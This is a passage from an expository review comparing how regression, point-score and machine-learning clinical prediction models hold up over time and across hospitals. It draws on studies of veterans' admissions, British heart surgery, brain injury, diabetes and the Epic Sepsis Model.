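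One possible reason they didn't is that a regression without interactions gives a predictor the same weight in every patient. The veterans' use of various drugs increased during these years. If doctors begin to prescribe a drug to healthier people, such a regression still adds the same amount of risk for each of them as before, but a forest may add it only for those who also have signs of serious illness. The study doesn't test this explanation.

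*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis that covers this work, also reports a companion study of death within 30 days of admission. The models were developed on veterans' admissions from 2006 and tested on admissions from 2007 to 2013. Discrimination again held up. Only the neural network stayed calibrated, but a logistic regression with an L2 penalty, as in ridge regression, drifted about as little as the random forest. The penalty adds a constant times the sum of the squared coefficients to the error minimised in fitting, which shrinks the coefficients and makes the predictions less extreme.

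In this study the drift followed changes in case mix, not changes in the death rate or in the associations. A change in case mix can increase the average error from a fault the model already had, as an invented example shows. Suppose a regression has an intercept of −4 and gives each of three risk factors a coefficient of 0.8 when the true value is 0.7. Its prediction is exactly right for a patient with none of the factors, but for a patient with all three it predicts a risk of 16.8% when the true risk is 13.0%. If patients with all three grow from 5% to 20% of admissions, their contribution to the average overprediction rises from 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points, although nothing about the disease has changed. A penalty that shrinks exaggerated coefficients reduces this error. Fitting a straight line to a curved risk can produce similar drift, but a penalty would help less in that case.

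The penalised regression is relevant to interpretability because, like an ordinary regression, it is a weighted sum that a person can write down. Its stability supports Friedman's reply to Hand that what counts is how strictly the modeller limits a model's fit to the data. The thesis still concludes that regressions in general need checking and updating more often than machine-learning models.

The two studies drew on the same hospitals, so they are not independent tests, and their patients were veterans, who are mostly older men. Neither study tested a point score. They are still among the strongest evidence against the view that simpler models deteriorate more slowly, because each tracked its models' performance on national data for at least seven years.

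### British heart surgery, 2012 to 2019

In *Comparison of machine learning techniques in prediction of mortality following cardiac surgery*, a Bristol group (Sinha, Dong and colleagues, 2023) came close to isolating the effect of a model's form. They used records of 227,087 adult heart operations in Britain, after which 6,258 patients (2.8%) died. They trained several models on operations from 2012 to 2016 and tested them on those from January 2017 to March 2019. Every model used the 18 predictors of EuroSCORE II, and the group also tested EuroSCORE II itself.

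The table gives each model's AUROC and its expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and observed mortality across groups of patients sorted by predicted risk. The retrained models' figures for 2012–2016 come from cross-validation, so they are also for held-out patients.

| Model | AUROC, 2012–2016 | AUROC, 2017–2019 | Calibration error, 2012–2016 (percentage points) | Calibration error, 2017–2019 (percentage points) |
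|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSCORE II | 0.814 | 0.818 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Retrained logistic regression | 0.818 | 0.822 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Neural network | 0.817 | 0.820 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Random forest | 0.824 | 0.834 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| XGBoost | 0.826 | 0.834 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

EuroSCORE II and the retrained regression have the same form and predictors, so differences in their performance mostly reflect the newer, local data. Retraining added only 0.004 to the AUROC in the later period but cut the calibration error by more than half. The retrained regression and XGBoost were trained on the same patients, so their differences reflect model complexity. XGBoost's AUROC was 0.012 higher, but its calibration error was also higher, at 0.39 points compared with 0.23 for the regression. Comparing only EuroSCORE II with XGBoost would have suggested that using trees improved calibration, even though retraining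 the regression improved it more.

No model was worse at ranking the later patients than the earlier ones, and XGBoost's lead over the regression grew from 0.008 to 0.012. At a treatment threshold of 25%, XGBoost's net benefit was 0.00217, against 0.00154 for the regression and 0.00140 for EuroSCORE II. This gain in net benefit over the regression is equivalent to identifying six more of the patients who die per 10,000 operations, with no extra false alarms. Sinha and colleagues call the clinical impact modest, and most patients had a predicted risk below 10%, far below the 25% threshold.

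In *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, the same group (Dong, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) looked for gradual change within the test period. They calculated each model's performance month by month and concluded that all of the models had declined, with EuroSCORE II performing worst throughout. Their main measure is the geometric mean of five numbers: the AUROC, 1 minus the calibration error, 1 minus the Brier score, the net benefit averaged over all thresholds, and the F1 score, which combines the share of deaths that a model predicted with the share of its predicted deaths that occurred.

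One of the paper's reviewers objected that these numbers measure different things, so nobody can say what a change in their average means. In *Authors' Response to Peer Reviews* (2024), Dong and colleagues reply that a single figure lets people rank models when the separate measures disagree. But an average can also hide a faulty component, which seems to have happened here.

Dong and colleagues report a calibration error of 36 percentage points for EuroSCORE II, which is not possible given their other figures. The score's average prediction was about 3% for survivors and 12% for patients who died, or a little over 3% overall, and fewer than 3% of patients died. Sinha and colleagues found an error of half a point on the same operations. A mistake in scaling the score would explain the discrepancy. The composite is 0.541 for EuroSCORE II and 0.717 for the retrained regression. More than 90%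 of that difference (on a logarithmic scale) comes from the three components that depend heavily on the size of the predicted risks. With Sinha and colleagues' calibration error and Brier score, and a net benefit like the other models', EuroSCORE II would have a composite of about 0.7.

The confidence intervals are also far too narrow. XGBoost's composite is 0.728, with a 95% interval from 0.728 to 0.729. Dong and colleagues drew 1,000 random resamples of the patients, and the composite varied between resamples with a standard deviation of 0.005. An interval that reflected the limited number of patients would therefore extend about 0.01 in either direction. The published interval measures only how precisely the average across resamples is known, so drawing more resamples would narrow it even with the same patients. The interval of 0.834 to 0.834 that Sinha and colleagues give for XGBoost's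 AUROC appears to have the same problem.

With these cautions, the separate measures are more informative than the composite. Dong and colleagues fitted a line to each model's monthly AUROCs. Over the 27 months, the lines fall by about 0.010 for the random forest, 0.018 for XGBoost, 0.024 for the regression and 0.036 for the neural network. The order is different for calibration, where only the regression had no significant decline. However, each month contained only about 2,600 operations and 70 deaths. An AUROC from 70 deaths has a standard error of about 0.03, so even a trend over 27 months is uncertain by roughly as much as most of these AUROC declines.

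One result on the composite resembles Hand's bank loans. XGBoost's lead over the regression shrank from 0.014 in the first quarter of 2017 to 0.006 in the first quarter of 2019. But the lines through all 27 months are nearly parallel, so whether the lead shrinks depends on which two quarters one compares. EuroSCORE II had the lowest composite in both quarters and the smallest fall between them.

### A neural network that reads the whole record

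The Bristol studies gave every model the same 18 variables. Li, Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data*, instead tested BEHRT, a neural network that can draw on 3,858 codes for diagnoses, 390 for drugs, 1,439 for tests and 679 for procedures, together with the patient's age at each event. They compared it with Cox regressions that used the predictors of three established scores: QRISK3, Framingham and ASSIGN, a Scottish score. They also trained a random forest on each of the three sets of predictors.

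All seven models were trained on the same English general practice records to predict heart failure, stroke and coronary heart disease within five years. The regressions are therefore newly fitted models that use older lists of predictors, not the published scores themselves.

In one test, the researchers trained the models without patients from three regions of northern England, who made up 23% of the total, and then evaluated the models on those patients. The table gives the AUROC on held-out patients in ordinary cross-validation, followed by the AUROC in the three excluded regions.

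| Model | Heart failure | Stroke | Coronary heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEHRT | 0.954 → 0.909 | 0.957 → 0.932 | 0.951 → 0.929 |
| Regression, QRISK3's predictors | 0.895 → 0.883 | 0.874 → 0.865 | 0.838 → 0.830 |
| Random forest, QRISK3's predictors | 0.897 → 0.883 | 0.877 → 0.866 | 0.850 → 0.840 |

BEHRT's performance fell two to four times as much as the regression's, but BEHRT still ended well ahead. Its lead shrank by more than half for heart failure, from 0.059 to 0.026, but stayed nearly the same for coronary heart disease.

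Comparing the random forest with the regression is a better test of interpretability, because both had the same information. Their losses in performance differed by only 0.002 for each disease. Including the comparisons that used the Framingham and ASSIGN predictors, no forest's loss differed from the matching regression's by more than 0.006, and the forests did not always lose more. BEHRT's larger losses may therefore come as much from its thousands of codes, which local recording habits can affect, as from its complexity. The codes probably also explain its lead over the other models.

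The test over time gave similar results. The researchers trained the models on patients whose prediction date was in 2000 or earlier and tested them on patients from each year up to 2010. Every model ranked patients less well as the time since the training period grew, and BEHRT and the forests declined more than the regressions. BEHRT was still the most accurate and the best calibrated. The QRISK3 regression was second in calibration, but its predictions for high-risk patients were relatively poor, especially in the later years. All the models had the most difficulty with heart failure, whose incidence had changed much more than that of the other two diseases.

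Retraining every year kept each model's AUROC within 2% but did little to improve calibration. This is partly due to the delay that Hand described at the bank, since these tests applied even the newest model to patients at least five years more recent than those it was trained on.

The study's figures are weakened by how it treated patients who left their practice. It kept only people who developed the disease within five years or had five years of records without it. For heart failure, this removed about two-thirds of the roughly three million eligible patients. The exclusion also inflates the apparent risk. Suppose 2,000 people have a true five-year risk of 5%, with the events spread evenly, and half of them move away after two and a half years. Of the 1,000 who stay, 50 have the event. Of the 1,000 who leave, 25 have it before they go, and the study would discard the other 975. That leaves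 75 events among 1,025 people, an apparent risk of 7.3%. Every model was trained on the same selected patients, so the comparison between them is still fair in this respect. But good calibration in such a dataset doesn't mean a doctor could quote the risks to a patient.

The selection could also have helped BEHRT in particular. Because the records ended in 2015, anyone with a prediction date after 2010 could be in the dataset only if they had developed the disease, unless the researchers excluded prediction dates in the last five years. A network given the whole record might infer a late date from newer drugs and codes, whereas a short list of risk factors reveals little about the date. This would affect the cross-validation and the regional test, but not the test over time, whose prediction dates ended in 2010. BEHRT's lead in that test is therefore more convincing.

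### Robust training and newer data

*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested whether neural networks could be trained to lose less accuracy over time, using data from intensive-care patients in Boston. A network trained in the ordinary way on patients from 2008 to 2010 lost up to 0.090 in AUROC on patients from 2017 to 2019, with the largest loss in predicting sepsis.

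The researchers then trained networks on all the years up to 2016, with and without special techniques, including CORAL, which Gardner and colleagues also tested, and one that gives more weight to the years on which the network does worst. For some techniques, they also supplied up to 1,500 patients from the later period, without their outcomes. The techniques performed about as well as ordinary training, slightly better in some cases and slightly worse in others. Tuning mostly led to settings so weak that they barely affected the training, and stronger settings didn't help.

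Newer data made a larger difference. Ordinary training on patients up to 2016 recovered up to 0.049 of AUROC over training on the first three years alone. Training on patients from 2017 to 2019 added up to another 0.071. The study included no regressions, but in the feature-selection study that used the same database and nearly the same years, logistic regressions also became worse at predicting sepsis and long stays.

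Recent work on a wider range of models mostly finds the same pattern, in which the ranking of patients stays stable while the predicted risks drift. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* followed machine-learning models for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury. Their AUROCs did not change significantly over the years. Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis, but decision curves showed no effect on the models' clinical usefulness.

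*Validation is not enough* examined AI systems after hospitals had begun using them. Calibration worsened earlier and more than the AUROC, which often remained acceptable. The drift was more strongly associated with missing inputs, late data and changes in the available variables than with patients' demographics or the frequency of the outcome. These associations can't prove a cause, but they are consistent with the evidence from the Boston hospital's change of record system.

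However, discrimination can decline over time. *Emerging algorithmic bias* tested three models that predicted death, pneumonia and readmission in surgical patients between 2014 and 2023. All three became less accurate and less well calibrated. Repeated recalibration kept the predicted risks of death and pneumonia at about the right level but did not restore those models' accuracy.

### Regressions fitted to the same data

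Results differ on which kind of model keeps its calibration longer. In the veterans' data, the forest and the neural network kept theirs better than most regressions. In the data on British heart operations, the regression did slightly better, and Dong and colleagues report that in their earlier study at a single British hospital, calibration also drifted less in logistic regression than in a random forest.

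A study of hospital readmissions by Iwagami and colleagues, described in the review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, also favours regression. Logistic regression had calibration slopes of about 1 in later periods, while boosted trees and random forests had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93, and deep neural networks underestimated the risk of the patients most likely to return. The tree models' miscalibration was mild. With a slope of 0.9 and no other error, a predicted risk of 5% corresponds to a true risk of 6.6%, and a predicted risk of 80% to a true risk of 78%. Overfitting could also explain the low slopes, in which case the tree models were miscalibrated from the start and did not become so over time.

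The results may conflict because the tests differed in what changed and for how long. The heart-surgery test lasted just over two years and used 18 predictors that every British surgical unit records for a national audit. The kidney-injury test lasted nine years, during which the associations between predictors and outcome changed. A regression has little chance to become inaccurate in a short test with well-defined predictors. The penalised regression in the veterans' mortality study also shows that two models of the same form can drift by different amounts, so knowing that a model is a regression is not enough to predict how well it will last.

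Results for discrimination are more consistent. When regressions and black boxes were trained on the same predictors and patients, the regressions usually ranked later patients almost as well, and neither kind of model regularly lost more discrimination over time. The large differences appeared when the models had different information, as with BEHRT, or when one was years older, as with EuroSCORE II's calibration. None of these studies fitted a point score to the same data as its rivals, so they can't show how much rounding and banding add to the drift. A hospital that chooses a regression because it is interpretable has no good reason to expect it to stay accurate longer without maintenance, and the veterans' data are a reason to check its calibration at least as often as a black box's.

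## Comparisons across hospitals and countries

A model can also lose accuracy when it is used in another hospital or country. Researchers have measured this loss far more often for regression models than for black-box models.

### The usual loss

A research group at Tufts Medical Center in Boston keeps a registry of models that predict cardiovascular outcomes. For *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work*, the group took 1,382 models from the registry and searched for published tests of them on new patients. It found no tests for 807 models (58%) and 2,030 tests for the others, including 94 of a single model, the logistic version of EuroSCORE.

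The median AUROC on new patients was 0.73, and the median change in discrimination was −11.1%. This percentage measures how much of a model's advantage over guessing, which has an AUROC of 0.5, disappears:

change = (new AUROC − original AUROC) / (original AUROC − 0.5) × 100%

For example, a model that falls from 0.80 to 0.767 loses 0.033 of its original 0.30 advantage over 0.5, or 11%. A model that falls to 0.5 loses 100%. A quarter of the tests showed a loss of more than 32%, and another quarter showed a gain of more than 2.7%.

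Models lost more performance when the new patients differed more from the patients used to develop them. The median loss was 3.7% on patients from another period or place within the same dataset, 9.0% on a separate but similar group, and 17.2% on groups that clinicians judged to differ in an important way, such as how ill the patients were or how doctors treated them.

Some of the loss comes from overfitting, which inflated the original AUROCs, rather than from dataset shift. The Tufts group rated 529 of 556 models at high risk of bias, for reasons such as too few events for the number of predictors. These models had a median loss of 12%, compared with 0.9% for the 20 models at low risk.

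Case mix explains another part. In *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*, Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022) tested 104 models from the registry on patients from 17 clinical trials. The median AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64. For each test, they also calculated a model-based AUROC, the value the model would have if its predicted risks for the new patients were exactly right. A fall from the original AUROC to this figure is due to case mix, as in the earlier example of the specialist hospital, and any further fall is due to faults in the model.

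In the trials, the median model-based AUROC was 0.68. Gulati and colleagues attribute about half of the loss to case mix. Judging by the medians alone, the share would be two-thirds, because the fall from 0.76 to 0.68 makes up 0.08 of the total 0.12. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) put it at one-third, but they seem to have attributed the fall from 0.68 to 0.64 to case mix, when it reflects faults in the models. Case mix probably matters less outside trials, because trials tend to recruit patients who resemble each other.

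Calibration was also poor, with a median slope of 0.64 and an average error in the predicted risks of about half the event rate. Gulati and colleagues called a model harmful if its net benefit was lower than that of treating everyone or treating no one. Only 8% of the tests showed harm when the treatment threshold equaled the event rate, but 91% showed harm at some threshold between half and twice that rate.

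Almost all of these models were regressions, so the results show that interpretable models can lose much of their accuracy in a new place, but not whether black boxes would have lost more. Results for the same model also varied widely across datasets, with EuroSCORE's AUROC ranging from 0.48 to 0.90.

### Fifteen studies of brain injury

The closest thing to a controlled test comes from research on traumatic brain injury. Van der Ploeg, Nieboer and Steyerberg (2016), in *Modern modeling techniques had limited external validity in predicting mortality*, used data on 11,026 patients from 15 studies to predict death within six months. They used each of five methods to build a model from each study, then tested that model on the other 14 studies. This made 210 tests per method, and repeating the process with three sets of predictors brought the total to 630 per method. The smallest set contained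 age, the patient's ability to move in response to commands or pain, and pupil response to light. The largest had ten predictors, including findings from brain scans and two blood tests.

The studies took place between 1984 and 2004 and had death rates of 15% to 45%, so many of the tests involved a large shift. The table gives the median results with ten predictors, taken from van der Ploeg's thesis, *Prediction of Medical Outcomes with Modern Modelling Techniques* (2016).

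| Method | AUROC in the development study | AUROC in the other studies | Calibration slope in the other studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.812 | 0.757 | 0.78 |
| Random forest | 0.750 | 0.735 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine | 0.833 | 0.732 | 0.63 |
| Neural network | 0.878 | 0.674 | 0.32 |
| Single decision tree | 0.744 | 0.666 | 0.54 |

A support vector machine separates patients with and without the outcome by a boundary, which can be curved, and is usually a black box.

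For most methods, the first column comes from the training patients, so the falls in AUROC are not a fair comparison of robustness. The random forest's fall of 0.015 looks small partly because its first figure is already close to a held-out result. The software calculates that figure by predicting each patient's risk using only the trees trained without that patient.

The AUROCs in the other studies are comparable. Logistic regression had the highest with all three sets of predictors, and the single tree had the lowest. Both methods are interpretable, so interpretability did not ensure good performance in a new setting. The tree ranked patients less well than the random forest, which is much harder to interpret.

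Van der Ploeg suggests that the tree did badly because it divides age, a very strong predictor, into a few bands and so loses information. A tree also builds in interactions between predictors, which may not have been necessary in these data. A point score uses age bands too, but it can have more of them because it adds the predictors together instead of dividing patients into smaller groups at each split.

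Using ten predictors instead of three raised the neural network's AUROC from 0.763 to 0.878 in the development study but lowered it from 0.710 to 0.674 in the other studies. Half of the studies had fewer than 800 patients, and the researchers used the software's default settings for every method. The neural network's default settings did not penalize large weights, which left it especially prone to overfitting. Van der Ploeg doubted that better settings would have helped much in the other studies.

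The researchers also replaced the real outcomes with simulated ones. Even when a neural network generated these outcomes, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.726, compared with 0.641 for neural networks fitted to the simulated data. Van der Ploeg attributes this to a lack of strong nonlinear effects. Another likely reason is that the studies were too small for a neural network to learn a pattern another one had produced.

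### More training data and better settings

In *Machine learning algorithms performed no better than regression models for prognostication*, Gravesteijn, Nieboer and colleagues (2020) used nearly the same data but gave the flexible methods a better chance to perform well. They trained each method on about 10,000 patients from 14 of the 15 studies and tested it on the remaining study. They also tuned the flexible methods' settings. Every method used the same 11 predictors.

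In Gravesteijn and colleagues' study, the neural network's average AUROC for predicting death was 0.81, the same as that of logistic regression, boosted trees and the support vector machine. The random forest's was 0.79. In van der Ploeg's test, the neural network had been 0.08 behind the regression, so its poor result there seems to have come from small training sets and default settings. The regression improved too, by about 0.05. Gravesteijn and colleagues changed several things at once, so their results can't show how much of the improvement came from more patients, more varied studies or better settings.

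In the comparison of seven modelling methods, the study used for testing accounted for an estimated 97% of the variation in AUROC, and the choice of method accounted for 2%. For the calibration slope, the figures were 86% and 11%. These estimates apply only to those seven methods, which did not include an individual decision tree. Still, they suggest that a hospital choosing among well-fitted models would learn more from testing them on its own patients than from knowing which method produced them.

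The random forest had the worst calibration in this comparison, with a slope of 0.85, but the best in van der Ploeg's. One likely reason is that van der Ploeg recalibrated every model on its development patients before testing it elsewhere. Recalibration could correct the forest's overfitting because its predictions for those patients were close to held-out predictions. It could not do the same for the other models, because their overfitting did not show in predictions for the patients used to fit them.

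Gravesteijn and colleagues then tested the models on patients from CENTER-TBI, a European study that recruited between 2014 and 2018. The median age was 48, compared with 31 in the older studies. The models' AUROCs were 0.81 to 0.83, but both the regressions and the black-box models predicted too many deaths, with an average calibration intercept of −0.58. With this intercept and no other error, a predicted risk of 30% corresponds to a true risk of about 19%.

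In *Mortality prediction in severe traumatic brain injury using traditional and machine learning*, researchers trained models with 54 predictors on 2,804 patients in China and tested them on 1,113 in Europe. XGBoost, a black-box model, had an AUROC of 0.87 in the Chinese data and 0.88 in the European data, so it ranked patients about equally well in both places. It outperformed two kinds of regression, but by less when the models used fewer predictors.

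### Diabetes, fainting and heart failure

In *Logistic regression has similar performance to optimised machine learning algorithms*, Lynam, Dennis and colleagues (2020) compared logistic regression with six tuned machine-learning methods for distinguishing type 1 from type 2 diabetes. They trained the models on 960 adults in Exeter, 14% of whom had type 1, and tested them on 504 in the Oxford area, 21% of whom had type 1. All the models used the same seven predictors, including a test for antibodies associated with type 1.

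Regression had the highest AUROC in Oxford, 0.95, but every other method reached at least 0.92. The regression's predictions correlated at 0.99 with the neural network's, so the two models had learned almost the same rule. The AUROC of boosted trees fell the most, from 0.96 to 0.93, but they were better calibrated than the regression, with a slope of 0.98 compared with 0.90. The Oxford group included only 105 people with type 1, so these differences may be due to chance.

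The regression overestimated the chance of type 1 diabetes in people with predicted risks above 85%. This is unlikely to affect treatment, because doctors would usually give insulin at a much lower predicted risk. Untreated type 1 can be fatal, while giving insulin to someone with type 2 is mainly inconvenient and expensive.

None of these comparisons included a point score. In *Machine learning versus traditional methods for the development of risk stratification scores*, Grant, Joo and colleagues (2021) compared one, the Canadian Syncope Risk Score, with black boxes trained on the same patients, which the studies over time did not do. The score estimates the risk of death or another serious event within 30 days of an emergency department visit for fainting. Grant and colleagues trained four machine-learning models on data from the 4,030 patients used to develop the score, then tested the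 score and the models on the 3,819 patients from the score's validation study.

The point score had an AUROC of 0.902, compared with 0.903 for a penalised regression, 0.906 for a neural network, and 0.904 and 0.914 for two versions of boosted trees. The confidence intervals overlapped considerably, and the calibration slopes were similar. The black-box models had 43 variables available, but two of the machine-learning models matched the score with fewer predictors than it uses. Turning a regression into points therefore reduced discrimination only slightly here. However, all the patients came from a group of 11 Canadian emergency departments, so the study doesn't show how the models would perform in a very different health system.

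Takada, Nijman and colleagues (2021), in *Internal-external cross-validation helped to evaluate the generalizability of prediction models*, compared simpler and more complex models of the same type. They used the records of 871,687 people aged 55 or over from 225 English general practices to predict heart failure. They fitted eight Cox regressions to data from all but one practice, tested them on the remaining one, and repeated this for every practice.

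The table shows four of the models. The ranges are 95% prediction intervals, which estimate how well a model would perform in a new practice. The last column is the number of people who developed heart failure within five years divided by the number the model predicted.

| Model | Coefficients | Average C statistic | Expected C statistic in a new practice | Expected ratio of observed to predicted cases |
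|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four predictors | 4 | 0.792 | 0.741–0.835 | 0.60–1.53 |
| Eight predictors | 8 | 0.808 | 0.756–0.852 | 0.64–1.41 |
| Eight predictors with curves and interactions | 66 | 0.806 | 0.744–0.856 | 0.57–1.53 |
| The same with a penalty | 66 | 0.809 | 0.754–0.854 | 0.66–1.39 |

Adding nonlinear terms and interactions barely changed the average C statistic but made the results vary more between practices. Penalizing large coefficients removed most of the extra variation, which supports Friedman's argument about limiting complexity. Even the most stable model could be badly calibrated in a new practice, where the number of cases might be a third lower or 39% higher than predicted.

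Missing data may have favoured the simple models. More than 60% of people had no record of smoking, cholesterol or a blood test of kidney function, and the researchers filled the gaps using a method that assumed linear relationships. But Takada and colleagues, who did not test any black-box models, found similar results in a second dataset of 16,280 stroke patients from 14 countries, where few values were missing.

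### Multi-hospital evidence in 2026

Recent reviews still contain few direct comparisons. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* (Bakhit, Elsheikh and colleagues, 2026) reviews 13 studies of models that predict kidney injury 24 to 48 hours ahead. The AUROCs ranged from 0.72 to 0.99 in the original data and from 0.58 to 0.87 in new data, but the model with an AUROC of 0.99 had no external validation. Only two studies assessed calibration.

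The table gives results for four of the models. The Taiwanese hospitals used federated learning, in which each hospital trains a shared model on its own patients without sending their records to the others.

| Model | Original AUROC | AUROC in new data |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest with 20 variables, China | 0.85 | 0.74–0.81 at five hospitals |
| Federated model, Taiwan | 0.91 | 0.76–0.87 at four hospitals |
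| Boosted trees, United States | 0.88 | 0.84 and 0.82 |
| Neural network combining three designs, China and the United States | 0.72 | 0.58 and 0.80 |

Bakhit and colleagues conclude that using few variables and recalibrating locally matter more for performance in new hospitals than a complex design. Their best example is a random forest with 20 variables, which was well calibrated at all five outside hospitals and improved when researchers refitted it to local patients. But that model is still a black box, so it supports using fewer variables more than it supports interpretability. The conclusion is plausible, but the reviewed studies don't test it directly. The models predicted kidney injury in different groups of patients, and the only logistic regression had no external validation.

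The federated model was trained at several hospitals but still overestimated risk elsewhere. Training on more sites can expose a model to more kinds of patients and records, but a new hospital may differ from all the training sites.

A model can discriminate well at a new hospital and still be poorly calibrated there, as a small study of thyroid cancer shows. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, compared six algorithms for predicting which cancers would stop responding to radioactive iodine. The random forest they selected had an AUROC of 0.896 on held-out patients and 0.892 at a second hospital. But its calibration slope at the second hospital was only 0.30, so its predicted risks were far too extreme, and it predicted too many cases overall.

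The researchers call the forest explainable because they calculated how much each variable contributed to its predictions. They discovered the calibration problem by testing the forest on new patients, not from these explanations. Only 32 patients in the training data and 18 at the second hospital had the outcome, so all the results are uncertain.

Many models have no external validation. *Prediction models for immune checkpoint inhibitor-related cardiovascular toxicity*, a review of models that predict heart damage from cancer immunotherapy, found only seven with external validation, mostly on small samples. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models* reviewed seven models for patients with infections related to peritoneal dialysis, a treatment for kidney failure. Only one had external validation by the review's strict definition, and three did by a looser one. None had complete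 information on calibration.

### When complexity helped

The direct comparisons suggest that the number of useful variables matters more than the number of patients alone. The table lists the comparisons by training data size and gives AUROCs on new patients. Each black-box figure is for the black-box method that did best in that comparison, so it slightly overstates how well these methods perform.

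| Study | Training patients | Available predictors | Regression or point score | Best black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Ploeg and colleagues | 791 (median) | 10 | 0.757 | 0.735 |
| Lynam and colleagues | 960 | 7 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| *Mortality prediction in severe traumatic brain injury* | 2,804 | 54 | Lower than the black box | 0.88 |
| Grant and colleagues | 4,030 | 43 | 0.902 | 0.914 |
| Gravesteijn and colleagues | About 10,000 | 11 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

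The black-box models had higher AUROCs in the two studies with more than 40 predictors, though the difference in the fainting study was small and uncertain. With 11 predictors or fewer, they did no better than regression, even with about 10,000 training patients. BEHRT, which used thousands of codes, also still outperformed regression when tested in other regions of England. Very large datasets may allow a small gain with fewer predictors, as in British heart surgery, where XGBoost had a slight lead with 18 predictors.

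Small samples were a problem mainly for flexible methods whose settings had not been carefully tuned. The neural network did badly in van der Ploeg's test but well in Lynam's, although the training sets were of similar size. Lynam and colleagues tuned the network's settings, and their predictors separated the two groups of patients much more clearly than van der Ploeg's did.

The effect of training on several sites is harder to isolate, because combining sites usually also increases the number of patients. In the brain-injury data, both regression and black-box models performed better when studies were combined, and the neural network improved the most. A black box trained at one site may therefore perform better or worse than one trained at many. With data from several sites, developers can also leave out one site at a time and see how much performance varies, as Gravesteijn and Takada did.

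However, Gravesteijn and colleagues point out that models with more than about 50 predictors are difficult to validate elsewhere, because hospitals define and record clinical variables differently.

### Why one successful test is not enough

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is simply "validated". A successful test shows that a model worked for particular patients, with particular measurements, at a particular time, all of which can differ at the next hospital. Collins and colleagues add that "validated" can wrongly suggest that a model is ready for clinical use, when it may only mean that someone has tested it, perhaps with poor results.

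The COVID-19 model described earlier had an average C statistic of 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval for a new group ran from 0.63 to 0.87. The interval for the ratio of observed to predicted deaths ran from 0.23 to 1.89, so a hospital could have less than a quarter of the deaths the model predicted, or almost twice as many. Testing the model at one hospital would not show this range.

Measurements can differ even when the variable has the same name. The Wells score, a point score for blood clots in the lungs, includes a doctor's judgment of whether another diagnosis is less likely than a clot. In one study, doctors' agreement on this item had a kappa of only 0.50, where 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Two doctors may therefore give the same patient different totals, even though anyone can read how the score is calculated. A model can even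 become less accurate when measurements are more careful than those it was fitted to.

Van Calster and colleagues also describe a case of shortcut learning. A neural network for detecting hip fractures on X-rays had a C statistic of 0.78. This fell to 0.67 when researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in characteristics such as age and pain, and to 0.52, barely better than guessing, when they also matched the patients on details such as the scanner model and the urgency of the X-ray. Much of the network's performance therefore came from information about the patients and the hospital's procedures, not from signs of a fracture.

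Van Calster and colleagues recommend developing models at several sites, using the same definitions for each variable, and checking how much performance varies between sites. They also recommend testing a model locally before a hospital uses it. They question some journals' policy of requiring an external validation in every paper on a new model, because researchers may choose a setting where the model happens to do well. Good results at dozens of sites are much stronger evidence than one favourable test, but they can't guarantee good results at another site.

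Such tests also need enough patients. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 people with the outcome and at least 100 to 200 without it. The median test in the Tufts review had only 68 outcome events. Some of the wide variation between published results may therefore be due to chance.

Models need repeated testing, and short models are easier to test. Gulati and colleagues considered 674 cardiovascular models but could test only 104, most often because the trials had not recorded the variables that a model required. A hospital is more likely to have all the data for a model with five common variables than for one with fifty. A black box with equally few variables would share this advantage if its owner allowed other hospitals to run it.

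## Warning systems in use in hospitals

Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of many American hospitals, also supplies them with models that warn staff about patients in danger. The most closely studied is the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can make organs fail. Its first version was a regression and its second uses boosted trees, so hospitals have tried both kinds of model for the same job.

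### A secret regression

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes that version as a penalised logistic regression, which is normally an interpretable model. But it was a black box to most doctors and patients because Epic owns the model and opens its documentation only to customers.

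The software recalculates a patient's score, from 0 to 100, every 15 to 20 minutes. Epic suggested that hospitals alert staff at a threshold between 5 and 8. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026).

In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine published a test of the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. They found an AUROC of 0.63, which they called "substantially worse" than Epic's figure, as Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports. With a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case.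 Doctors had often found that case already, and the alerts identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but calls its definition, which relied on billing codes, "imprecise".

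Timing mattered a great deal. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) covered 77,582 stays at the same hospital, again with a threshold of 6. It used each patient's highest score up to each of three moments.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases with an alert | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
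| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before both the criteria and the first order for a related test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

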